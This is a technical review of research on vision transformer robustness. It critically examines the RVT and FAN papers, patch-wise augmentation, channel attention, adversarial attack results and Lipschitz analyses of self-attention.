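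The paper supports the mask directly with a picture of attention maps before and after the scaling, where the noisy activations disappear. If both maps come from one network, the noisy map isn't what a network without PAAS would produce. The network that produced them was trained with the scaling factors throughout, so its raw logits could be noisy wherever a small factor made the noise harmless.

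### What the matrices cost

RVT* has no class token, so each matrix covers 196 tokens and has 196² = 38,416 entries. This is a small addition, about as many parameters as DeiT-Ti's whole positional embedding. Ten blocks with one matrix each would add 0.38 million parameters.

The reported increase is six times that, from 8.6 million parameters in RVT-Ti to 10.9 million in RVT-Ti*. Augmentation adds no parameters, so PAAS must account for the difference. The extra 2.3 million parameters are enough for about 60 matrices, or six per block. This is consistent with the code file, where each attention head has its own matrix.

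The larger models don't follow the same pattern. RVT-S* gains 1.2 million parameters (about 31 matrices) and RVT-B* gains 5.6 million (about 146). RVT-S* apparently has PAAS in fewer blocks than RVT-Ti*, or fewer matrices in each, so results at different sizes are a little harder to compare.

The scaling adds only one multiplication per pair, which is negligible, and the reported total for RVT-Ti* stays at 1.3 billion operations per image. However, the matrix grows with the image. A 384 by 384 image has 576 patches of the usual size, so each matrix would need 331,776 entries, almost nine times as many.

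### PAAS against a learned embedding

Mao and colleagues compared PAAS with the ordinary learned embedding in RVT-Ti, putting each in the first one, five or ten blocks.

| Blocks | Embedding, clean (%) | PAAS, clean (%) | Embedding, FGSM (%) | PAAS, FGSM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 34.8 | 35.3 |

PAAS scores higher in every comparison, by 0.2 points on clean images and by 0.2 to 0.6 under FGSM. This consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but gaps this small could still be due to chance. With ten blocks, PAAS also adds over a quarter more parameters. An additive matrix of the same size would have been a fairer baseline and would have shown whether multiplying matters.

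"Towards Robust Vision Transformer" credits position-aware attention scaling (PAAS) with defending against PGD attacks and helping with corruptions. Its published comparison between PAAS and the positional embedding covers only clean accuracy and FGSM, so the evidence for the other benefits comes from RVT*, which also uses augmentation.

### Patch-wise augmentation

Accuracy under FGSM rises from 34.8% for RVT-Ti to 42.7% for RVT-Ti*. Most of the gain comes from patch-wise augmentation, which changes individual patches during training and does not affect how the finished network runs.

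Training first applies the usual augmentation to the whole image, such as cropping and flipping. It then treats the patches separately. Each transformation below has a 10% chance of being applied to a patch:

- a random crop that keeps 85% to 100% of the patch and stretches it back to full size;
- a horizontal flip;
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

If the draws are independent, about 27% of the patches (53 out of 196) change in some way. Mao and colleagues argue that ordinary augmentation transforms all patches alike, so it adds variety within patches but little in how they relate to one another.

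Any one of the three transformations gives about the same accuracy under FGSM as all three together. Noise alone gives 42.0%, cropping alone 41.5% and flipping alone 41.3%, while the full combination gives 41.7%, slightly below noise alone. Mao and colleagues describe the combination as better than any single transformation, but this is true only of clean accuracy, where the difference is 0.1 points.

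That 41.7% is one point lower than the 42.7% reported for the finished RVT-Ti*, though clean accuracy is 79.2% in both cases. If the augmentation tests left out PAAS, augmentation adds 6.9 points and PAAS adds 1. If they included it, PAAS adds 0.5 points, augmentation adds 6.4, and the remaining point is a difference between runs or a misprint. Either way, augmentation supplies at least four fifths of the gain.

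Why it works is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise barely helped against FGSM, and a flip adds no noise yet does almost as well here. All three make some patches fit badly with their neighbours. Perhaps the network learns to depend less on any one patch, or on edges that continue exactly across a border. Mao and colleagues didn't run a control with equally frequent extra changes to the whole image, so more augmentation of any kind might have helped.

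### Other architectures and larger models

Mao and colleagues added both techniques to three other transformers: DeiT, ConViT and PiT. ConViT's attention can start out behaving like a convolution, and PiT shrinks its grid of tokens in stages. The table lists the changes from each original model to its starred version, along with those for RVT.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE (negative is better) |
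| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Ti | +2.2 | +7.6 | +2.9 | −3.2 |
| ConViT-Ti | +1.1 | +6.0 | +2.1 | −2.8 |
| PiT-Ti | +1.4 | +7.3 | +2.8 | −2.4 |
| RVT-Ti | +0.8 | +7.9 | +7.2 | −1.2 |
| DeiT-S | +0.7 | +1.6 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| ConViT-S | +0.3 | +1.3 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| PiT-S | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.1 |
| RVT-S | +0.2 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| RVT-B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

Every entry is an improvement, so the techniques carry over to other designs, but the large gains are confined to the tiny models. Under FGSM, the gain for RVT shrinks from 7.9 points in the tiny model to 0.5 in RVT-S* and 0.7 in RVT-B*. This is odd for an augmentation that is supposed to work by reducing overfitting, because one would expect larger networks to overfit more and so benefit more. The gains under PGD hold up better, at 1.5 to 2.5 points in every model above the tiny size.

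In DeiT-Ti, ConViT-Ti and PiT-Ti, the improvement under PGD is well under half the improvement under FGSM. The techniques may help these networks partly by making a single gradient step less effective, an effect that PGD's several steps partly undo.

RVT-Ti is the exception, gaining 7.2 points under PGD, from 11.7% to 18.9%. Its parts had helped less together than separately, so the two techniques may be recovering some of the robustness lost when the parts were combined. The resulting model, RVT-Ti*, has half the parameters of DeiT-S and beats it under FGSM (42.7% against 40.7%) and PGD (18.9% against 16.7%), though its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower and its mCE is 2.4 points worse.

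Neither technique adds much to the starred models' robustness to corruptions. Mao and colleagues report that RVT-S*, with an mCE of 49.4, beat the leading ResNet-50 method on the ImageNet-C leaderboard by 4.2 points, but plain RVT-S, at 50.1, was already 3.5 points ahead. The starred models also trained on mild Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruptions in the test.

### Stronger attacks

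Nobody seems to have tested PAAS on its own under AutoAttack or after adversarial training. Adversarially trained weights are available for RVT-Ti, but apparently not for a version with PAAS.

Later work has mostly used PAAS together with other techniques. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) adds two techniques to existing transformers and measures clean accuracy and mCE. Its RVT-B baseline has 82.6% clean accuracy and an mCE of 46.8. These match the published figures for RVT-B*, so the baseline probably includes PAAS.

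## Does self-attention suppress noise by grouping tokens?

Mao and colleagues thought that adversarial attacks make attention noisy, and they designed position-aware attention scaling to repair it. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2022 that self-attention already removes noise by grouping tokens that belong together. They built the fully attentional network (FAN) to strengthen this effect. They trained their networks in the ordinary way and tested them on corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C, not on adversarial attacks.

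Self-attention may suppress noise by averaging similar tokens. Suppose 25 tokens show the same blue sky, each with its own independent noise. Their average still shows sky, but the noise is only a fifth as large. A blur would also reduce the noise, but it would mix the sky with a bird flying across it. Attention can in principle average only the tokens that match. Like average pooling, this works much better against random noise than against an attacker.

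### Counting the groups

Zhou and colleagues looked for groups with spectral clustering, which works from a table of similarities between tokens. For the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ leaving a block, the table is

$$S_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j$$

and the number of large eigenvalues of $S$ estimates the number of groups. For example, take 196 tokens of length one in three perfect groups of 100, 60 and 36, where tokens are identical within a group and at right angles to those in the others. Then $S$ has the eigenvalues 100, 60 and 36, and the other 193 are zero. With less tidy groups, the small eigenvalues are no longer exactly zero, so one needs a threshold to decide which ones count.

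In ViT-S, the number of large eigenvalues fell over the middle blocks. When Zhou and colleagues fed the network pure Gaussian noise instead of a photograph, the size of the resulting features shrank over the same blocks. In ResNet-50, the noise shrank less overall. It shrank mainly where the network reduces its resolution and levelled off across the ordinary convolution blocks. Zhou and colleagues concluded that grouping and robustness are correlated.

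The noise experiment is a poor test of how a network handles a corrupted photograph. Noise $\delta$ changes the features of an image $x$ by $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$, and for a nonlinear network, $f(\delta)$ alone doesn't determine that difference. Attention weights also depend on content, and pure noise contains no objects or regions, such as a bird or the sky, whose tokens could be grouped.

The two curves may also partly measure the same thing. The eigenvalues of $S$ add up to $\sum_i \|z_i\|^2$, the total squared size of the features. When the features shrink, so do the eigenvalues, and fewer of them pass a fixed threshold. If both curves came from the same noise features, they would tend to fall together whether or not the tokens formed groups. A threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue would avoid this, but the paper describes its threshold only as predefined.

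$S$ can also have few large eigenvalues because attention has averaged the tokens too much. If all 196 tokens become identical, $S$ has just one large eigenvalue, and the differences between parts of the image are lost. According to earlier theory reviewed in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), this happens in a network of attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward layers. Skip connections prevent it, and the cluster images in Zhou and colleagues' paper do separate objects from background. But counting large eigenvalues isn't enough to distinguish useful averaging from excessive averaging.

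### Attention as a clustering step

To explain the groups, Zhou and colleagues used the information bottleneck, a way of compressing data while keeping what is relevant to some target. Here the data are noisy tokens $X$, the target is their clean version $X'$, and the task is to find a code $Z$ that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;X')$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favours forgetting the input and the second favours remembering its clean content, with $\beta$ setting the balance. It has to be greater than 1. Since $Z$ depends on $X'$ only through $X$, it can't reveal more about $X'$ than about $X$, so at $\beta = 1$ the objective is never below zero, and a code that ignores the image entirely already reaches zero. (The main text of the paper leaves $\beta$ out, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

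Applied to clustering, the bottleneck leads to an algorithm with two alternating steps. The first assigns each token $x_i$ to each cluster centre $\mu_c$ with a probability that falls with distance, and the second moves each centre to the weighted mean of its tokens. Zhou and colleagues make four assumptions:

- the noise around each token is Gaussian and very small;
- each cluster is Gaussian;
- all clusters have the same covariance $\Sigma$;
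- the centres are scaled so that $\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c = 1$.

The squared distance between a token and a centre is then

$$(\mu_c - x_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_c - x_i) = 1 + x_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i - 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i$$

The first two terms are the same for every centre, so they cancel when the probabilities are normalised. Leaving out a factor for the size of the cluster, the assignment becomes

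$$q(c \mid i) = \frac{\exp(2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(2\mu_{c'}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_i)}$$

This is a softmax over dot products, as in attention. The tokens multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$ correspond to queries, the old centres to keys, and the tokens themselves to values. Zhou and colleagues therefore interpret each attention layer as one clustering step, and a stack of layers as repeated steps.

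Self-attention doesn't exactly match the clustering step, because their softmaxes normalise over different things. In the clustering step, the softmax divides each input token's weight among the centres, so the centres compete for it. In self-attention, it divides each output token's weight among the inputs, so all the outputs can draw on the same few tokens. The paper's formula for a single centre has the first kind of normalisation, while its matrix version has the second. Slot Attention, an add-on module in which a few slots compete for tokens, matches the derivation better. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a fix for ordinary attention, which tends to group patches by low-level similarity instead of by object.

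A smaller error is that the printed formula weights each cluster by $\log(n_c/n)$, where $n_c/n$ is the cluster's share of the tokens. The logarithm of a share is negative, so the assignment probabilities would be negative too. The usual update uses the share itself, and this correction does not change the main idea.

Even with these points repaired, the proposition would show only that attention with suitable weights can carry out a clustering step, not that attention causes robustness. The derivation doesn't imply that training gives a ViT those weights, that clustering the tokens of a snowy photograph leads to the right label, or that a stack of convolutions can't group tokens as well. Real blocks also add the attention output to the old token and then apply a feed-forward network, and the clustering algorithm does neither.

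Wang and colleagues later modelled each token as a signal in one low-dimensional subspace plus some noise in the others. They proved that every attention layer improves the signal-to-noise ratio if its queries, keys and values all project onto these subspaces. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) had already derived attention-like layers from a similar denoising problem. These are good reasons to think that attention can remove noise, but both derivations fix the weights to suit the noise.

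### Do trained networks group their tokens?

Zhou and colleagues began from the observation that objects emerge as segments in ViTs "during image classification", citing *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). But Caron and colleagues found this in ViTs trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, and reported that the effect is much weaker in ViTs trained to classify with labels, as the FAN networks were. They measured the overlap between attention maps and the true outlines of objects. For a ViT-S with 16-pixel patches, the overlap was 22.0% with random weights, 27.3% after training with labels and 45.9% after DINO.

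Li and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They trained a small probe to predict from two tokens whether their patches belong to the same object. Always answering "no" gives 72.6% accuracy. The probe reached 84.2% on a ViT-L trained with labels, 90.2% on the best DINOv2 model, and only 76.3% on a ViT-L trained to fill in hidden patches. All of these networks use self-attention, so the amount of grouping must depend heavily on the training objective. The ViT trained with labels does carry a clear grouping signal, which supports Zhou and colleagues. The signal peaks about 40% of the way through the network, which fits their finding about the middle blocks.

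Results vary just as much among networks trained without labels. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports tests that use the similarities between an image's patches to split it into objects, much as Zhou and colleagues did. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored far below the original DINO. On one video benchmark, a small DINOv2 model scored 23.7%, but its score rose to 69.6% after the researchers scaled down one group of feature directions that dominated the similarities.

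Grouping doesn't require attention either. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, a CNN, also separates figure from background in its features after being trained to fill in hidden image patches.

The groups would also have to stay stable when the image is corrupted to help, and FAN's attention seems unstable. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* reports that Gaussian noise can completely change which tokens FAN's last attention layer relies on. Two techniques that spread the attention over more tokens lowered FAN-B-Hybrid's mCE from 46.1 to 43.7, so the original attention was evidently not filtering noise as well as it could.

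### ResNet-50 and ViT-S with the same recipe

Zhou and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence than their theory. To separate the effects of architecture and training, they trained ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe and then improved it in two steps.

| Model | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| + DeiT recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 69.7 |
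| + squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| + strided convolution | 80.2 | 52.1 | 61.6 |
| ViT-S, DeiT recipe | 79.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 |

ViT-S's lead over ResNet-50 on corrupted images shrank from 19.2 points to 5.9, so more than two thirds of it came from factors other than self-attention. The remaining 5.9 points are harder to attribute to such factors, because the final two models have almost the same clean accuracy and similar sizes (25 million parameters for ResNet-50 and 22 million for ViT-S).

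Zhou and colleagues suggest that this remaining gap may come from self-attention. However, the two networks differ in many other ways:

- ViT-S cuts the image into 16-pixel patches at once, while ResNet-50 starts on a fine grid and shrinks it in stages. Fine stages made some of Mao and colleagues' versions of DeiT-Ti less robust to corruptions.
- ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales features with averages collected during training. Those averages may not suit corrupted images. ViT-S uses layer normalisation, which calculates them afresh for each token.
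- ViT-S has positional embeddings and wide feed-forward networks.
- The shared recipe was developed for DeiT, and a CNN might do better with another.

Nor is this a comparison between a network with attention and one without. Squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel of the features according to the image, and Zhou and colleagues themselves class it as attention. It appears to add 6.2 points on ImageNet-C, slightly more than the final gap between the two models. That figure is uncertain, though. The paper's main results table lists a ResNet-50 that also has 79% clean accuracy but scores 50.6% on ImageNet-C instead of 43.9%. If that is the same network without squeeze-and-excitation, the rescaling hardly helped. (The retention printed for the 43.9% model is also wrong: it should be 56%, not 46%.)

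### ConvNeXt and Swin

ConvNeXt is a better comparison for a ViT because its designers modernised a CNN with ideas from transformers, including layer normalisation and larger filters, but left out self-attention. Zhou and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with DeiT-S and Swin-T on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a dataset for labelling every pixel in street scenes. The Cityscapes scores measure how much the predicted labels overlap with the correct ones.

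| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Retention (%) | Cityscapes clean (%) | Cityscapes corrupted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 79.9 | 58.1 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 82.1 | 59.1 | 72.0 | 79.0 | 54.2 |
| Swin-T | 28 | 81.3 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 78.0 | 47.3 |

On ImageNet-C, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy is one point higher than DeiT-S's, while DeiT-S retains 0.7 points more of its clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues cite this retention and DeiT-S's smaller size as evidence that global self-attention still has an advantage. But ConvNeXt-T also has a lower mean corruption error (54.8 against 56.2), so it seems fairer to call the two about equally robust on ImageNet-C. DeiT-S does have a small advantage on corrupted street scenes.

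The base-size models show the same pattern in the appendix, where ConvNeXt-B scores 63.6% on ImageNet-C and DeiT-B scores 62.7%, although DeiT-B retains slightly more. The main table gives 61.7% for ConvNeXt-B, but this looks like a copying error because the same table lists that figure for ConvNeXt-S. The 63.6% matches the average of the separate corruption scores in the appendix.

A CNN can therefore match a plain ViT on corrupted images without self-attention, so ResNet-50's weaker performance isn't due to a general weakness of convolution. Attention may still suppress noise in the ViT, since the two networks could be robust for different reasons.

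Swin-T is clearly the weakest of the three. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem with windows to the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. With global attention, there is usually a useful token to attend to. A small window of plain background may not contain one, so a meaningless token may receive a high weight. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that windows prevent groups from forming across the whole image.

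The second reason is doubtful because ConvNeXt's filters are also local, yet it doesn't share Swin's problem. Grouping may not need to connect distant patches anyway. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that, in pretrained ViTs, the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens with the distance between them, down to a low but nonzero level. The softmax explanation fits the comparison with ConvNeXt better, since a convolution's weights don't have to sum to one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, for example by giving each window an extra empty token to absorb unwanted attention.

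### How FAN's channel attention works

Each token is made up of separate numbers called channels, and different attention heads write to different channels. Zhou and colleagues thought that a robust network should be able to select among these channels, so FAN adds a second kind of attention that works across them.

Let $Z$ be the output of the ordinary attention, with $d$ rows for the channels and $n$ columns for the tokens. Each row is a map of where in the image one channel is active. The first version of channel attention is

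$$\text{CA}(Z) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W'_Q Z)(W'_K Z)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right)\text{MLP}(Z)$$

Two learned matrices, $W'_Q$ and $W'_K$, turn the maps into queries and keys. The dot product of a query and a key is large when their channels are active in the same places. The softmax turns these products into a $d \times d$ table of weights, and each output channel is a weighted sum of the channels leaving the feed-forward network. Channels that are active together reinforce one another, and a channel that matches no other has little influence.

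This has two drawbacks. The table grows with the square of the number of channels, which requires a lot of computation in designs with wide final stages. The softmax also gives most channels weights close to zero, so they contribute little, although there is no obvious reason why one useful channel should suppress another.

The cheaper version, efficient channel attention (ECA), replaces the table with one number per channel:

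$$\text{ECA}(Z) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{W'_Q\,\sigma(Z)\,\sigma(\bar Z)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right) \odot \text{MLP}(Z)$$

It first averages the channels at each token, which gives a single map $\bar Z$ of overall activity. The softmax $\sigma$ then normalises this map and each channel's own map so that every map sums to one over the image. It takes the dot product of each channel's map with the overall map, combines these products using the matrix $W'_Q$, and applies a sigmoid to get a number between 0 and 1 for each channel. Finally, it multiplies each channel of the feed-forward output by that channel's number, which is the same at every token. This gate can scale a channel down but doesn't mix it with others.

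Taken literally, the formula keeps every gate near 0.5 for every image unless $W'_Q$ greatly enlarges the dot products between maps. Two maps that each sum to one have a dot product of at most 1, or about 1/196 if they are flat. Dividing by $\sqrt{196} = 14$ gives at most 0.07, and the sigmoid of 0.07 is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for an input of zero.

### What the channel ablation shows

Zhou and colleagues trained FAN-S with three kinds of channel attention. One is squeeze-and-excitation, which averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through a small network and applies a sigmoid gate.

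| Channel attention in FAN-S | Memory (MB) | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | 235 | 81.3 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 126 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 50.0 |
| Efficient version (ECA) | 127 | 82.5 | 64.6 | 47.7 |

ECA is the best by a clear margin, though its higher clean accuracy could account for about half of that. More importantly, squeeze-and-excitation, a standard part of CNNs since 2018, does at least as well as true self-attention over channels. If FAN's robustness came from queries, keys and a softmax, self-attention should have done better than squeeze-and-excitation.

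The table has no row for FAN without channel attention, so the nearest baseline is ViT-S at 58.0%. But FAN-S has 28 million parameters, compared with 22 million for ViT-S, and the finished FAN also has a depth-wise convolution in its feed-forward network, learned scaling of its residual connections and two extra attention blocks for the class token. The ECA row has the same clean accuracy and mCE as the finished FAN-S, which suggests that the ablation models include these parts too. Tian and colleagues found that adding the convolution alone to DeiT-S lowers its mCE by 2.2 points. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, RVT-S*, which has that convolution but no channel attention, has an mCE of 51.4, the same as the first row of the table, with fewer parameters.

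They also added FAN blocks to three architectures:

| Base model | ImageNet-C before (%) | ImageNet-C with FAN (%) | mCE before | mCE with FAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 58.1 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 51.4 |
| Swin-T | 55.4 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59.1 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 53.1 |

The ViT figures match the self-attention row of the ablation, so ECA would presumably raise the gain from 3.6 points to 6.5. Swin gains 4.0 points (the paper's text gives 5%), enough to overtake DeiT-S while still using windows. ECA might help Swin because its gate is computed from the whole image, which gives each window some information about the rest. ConvNeXt-T gains the least.

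Zhou and colleagues noticed that token groups form mostly in the later layers, so they built FAN-Hybrid with ConvNeXt blocks in the first two stages and FAN blocks afterwards. FAN-S-Hybrid scores 64.7% on ImageNet-C, against 64.5% for the all-attention FAN-S, so early self-attention adds nothing measurable to FAN's robustness. On segmentation of corrupted street scenes, the hybrid scores 66.4%, against 59.6% for SegFormer-B2, a transformer of similar size designed for segmentation.

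FAN looks more like a generally better classifier than like a noise filter. If it worked mainly by suppressing noise, its gains should be largest on noisy images. But compared with DeiT-S, FAN-S is on average 6.4 points more accurate over the study's four kinds of noise and 7.7 points more accurate over its four kinds of blur. It also gains 8.4 points on snow but only 0.5 on frost.

### Is a channel gate evidence for attention?

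ECA is probably not evidence for self-attention, because it has no weights for pairs of tokens, only one number per channel. Zhou and colleagues call the network "fully attentional" because these numbers, like attention weights, depend on the image and come from dot products. But squeeze-and-excitation, which CNNs used before vision transformers existed, also computes its numbers from the image, though without dot products.

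FAN's results support the broader idea that weighting each channel according to the image helps with corruptions. Confirming even this would require a control that the ablation lacks, a gate with learned values that stay the same for every image. Crediting self-attention over tokens would require replacing only the token mixer while keeping FAN's gates, convolutions and training fixed. Adding FAN to ConvNeXt-T comes closest, but it changes too much at once to show whether self-attention is responsible.

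### FAN under adversarial attack

*Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?* (Medewar and Kavitkar, 2023) tests six normally trained FAN models and a DeiT-S against adversarial attacks. Besides FGSM and PGD, it uses the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table shows attack success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, counting only images the model classified correctly before the attack. Lower is better.

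| Attack | DeiT-S (%) | FAN-S-ViT (%) | FAN-S-Hybrid (%) | FAN-B-ViT (%) | FAN-B-Hybrid (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.3 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 31.9 | 36.2 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 85.1 | 81.7 | 80.4 | 69.4 | 79.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 96.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 89.4 | 94.7 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 76.8 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 72.6 | 81.4 |
| MIM | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 81.3 | 92.4 |

They conclude that FANs are less vulnerable than traditional ViTs, but the results barely support this at the small size. FAN-S-ViT is 1.4 points better than DeiT-S under FGSM, a gap that could be due to chance with about 800 images. It is 2.5 points better under ten-step PGD but 4.6 points worse under BIM. Its lead on corrupted images is larger, at more than six points. FAN-B-ViT is better than DeiT-S under every attack in the table, but it has two and a half times as many parameters. FAN-B-Hybrid is nearly the same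 size as FAN-B-ViT and has no such lead over DeiT-S.

Medewar and Kavitkar don't state the perturbation size $\epsilon$. They report a largest change of about 2.0 for most attacks and 1.5 for BIM, without a unit, so these results can't be compared with those at 1/255. Their DeiT-S also has 81.6% clean accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the standard model, so it may be a version trained with distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another.

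Their transfer attacks raise a further doubt. They computed perturbations on DeiT-S, kept the ones that fooled it and tried them on the FANs. With MIM, all of these images fooled all six FANs, while the white-box attack, computed on the FANs themselves, succeeded only 81% to 94% of the time. This suggests the white-box attack was weak, although the selection may explain part of the gap, because images that fool one network tend to be easy to attack on others.

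Medewar and Kavitkar also take the transfer rates below 100% under FGSM and PGD as a sign that FANs are more robust than DeiT-S. But every image in that test had already fooled DeiT-S, so no FAN could have done worse than DeiT-S. The comparison would have been fair if they had also tested DeiT-S on perturbations computed on a FAN.

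## How does a perturbation pass through attention, and can attention be redesigned to limit it?

Zhou and colleagues argued that attention filters noise, and Mao and colleagues thought it becomes noisy under attack. Both could be right, because a small change to the image can pass through an attention layer in two ways.

### Values and weights

Write $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ for the attention output of token $i$. Suppose a perturbation changes the values by small amounts $dv_j$ and the logits by $ds_{ij}$. The softmax then changes the weights by

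$$da_{ij} = a_{ij}\Big(ds_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\,ds_{ik}\Big)$$

A weight grows only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average for the row. Applying the product rule to $y_i$ and collecting terms gives

$$dy_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j \;+\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - y_i)\,ds_{ij}$$

The first term averages the changes in the values. It is the only term for token mixers with fixed weights, such as average pooling, where every weight is $1/n$. The second term comes from the shift in the weights. It is zero if all the values are equal, if all the logits in the row change by the same amount, or if one token already has all the weight. It is large if attention is split between tokens with very different values.

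Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive an equivalent formula that separates the logit change into a part from the query and a part from the key:

$$ds_{ij} = \frac{dq_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot dk_j}{\sqrt d}$$

Long queries and keys therefore make attention more sensitive, because the same perturbation changes the logits by more.

If attention is over two tokens, A and B, with equal logits and values of 1 and 3, the output is 2. If an attacker perturbs B so that its value rises by 0.2, B's logit may also change.

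| Change in B's logit | Weight on B | Output | Change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fixed weights) | 0.500 | 2.100 | +0.100 |
| +0.2 | 0.550 | 2.210 | +0.210 |
| −0.2 | 0.450 | 1.990 | −0.010 |

When the logit rises with the value, attention doubles the damage. When the logit falls, attention almost cancels it.

In the last row, reversing the perturbation wouldn't help the attacker. If B's value falls by 0.2 and its logit rises by 0.2, the output is again 1.990. Attention would therefore protect a network in which the same feature always raised the value and lowered the logit. But a token in ViT-Base has 768 numbers, from which each head computes a key and a value of 64 numbers each, so the attacker can search many directions for one in which the two changes reinforce each other.

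The feed-forward networks can enlarge a perturbation too. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) tracked 500 attacked images through a ViT-Base. The attack pushed the class token towards its state for an image of another class. The representations of clean and attacked images stayed similar for the first three layers, drifted apart over the next six and separated sharply in the last three. Some late separation was inevitable because the attack targeted the final state. The feed-forward outputs diverged earlier and more strongly than the attention outputs, although the attention outputs also diverged a lot near the end. Redesigning attention alone may therefore leave much of the perturbation's growth in place.

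### How fast can the output change?

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $K$ is 3, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.3. For layers applied in sequence, the product of their constants is an upper bound for the whole. Fully connected and convolutional networks with the usual nonlinearities therefore have a finite constant, no larger than the product of the norms of their weight matrices.

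Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and one token is zero. All of that token's logits are then zero, so it attends equally to all $N$ tokens and its output is their mean. Moving it slightly away from zero tilts its attention towards the tokens on one side, and the output changes at the rate

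$$w\,\text{Var}(x) + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $w$ is the product of the query and key weights. With $w = 1$ and three tokens at 0, $c$ and $-c$, the rate is 1 for $c = 1$, 67 for $c = 10$ and 6,667 for $c = 100$. The variance comes from the second term of the derivation and has no upper limit.

A ViT avoids this extreme case because it normalises its tokens before attention. Layer normalisation puts every token on an ellipsoid whose size depends only on learned parameters, so there is a radius $R$ that no token exceeds. Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is then at most

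$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}$$

for $n$ tokens, where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices.

A finite constant can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimated a quantity no larger than $\|A\|R^2$ at between 100 and 1,000. If $\|A\|R^2$ were 100 in a ViT with 197 tokens, the bound would be about 4,900 times the norm of $V$. Real inputs usually produce smaller constants. On ordinary text of length $n$, the measured constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, while on inputs constructed to be difficult it grew as $\sqrt n$, like the bound.

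Normalisation can also enlarge a perturbation. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries. If those entries are nearly equal, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it enlarges the token and any change to it.

### Is spread-out attention safer?

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, argue that attention is more robust when each token attends to many others. They work on detecting anomalies, such as defects in industrial products or tumours in brain scans. Despite its name, their defence is for perturbations of the whole image. In a normally trained ViT, accuracy fell less under PGD on images where attention was more spread out. Adversarial training also spread the attention out.

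Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training that favours spread-out attention in the last layer:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k} A_{ijk}\,\mathbf{1}(A_{ijk} \le \delta)}$$

$A_{ijk}$ is the weight that patch $j$ gives patch $k$ in head $i$, and $\delta$ is one divided by the number of patches. The penalty falls as small weights grow and is lowest when all the weights are equal.

The table shows detection scores with and without the penalty, on clean images and under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255. The score is the percentage chance that the model rates a random anomalous image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50 on clean images.

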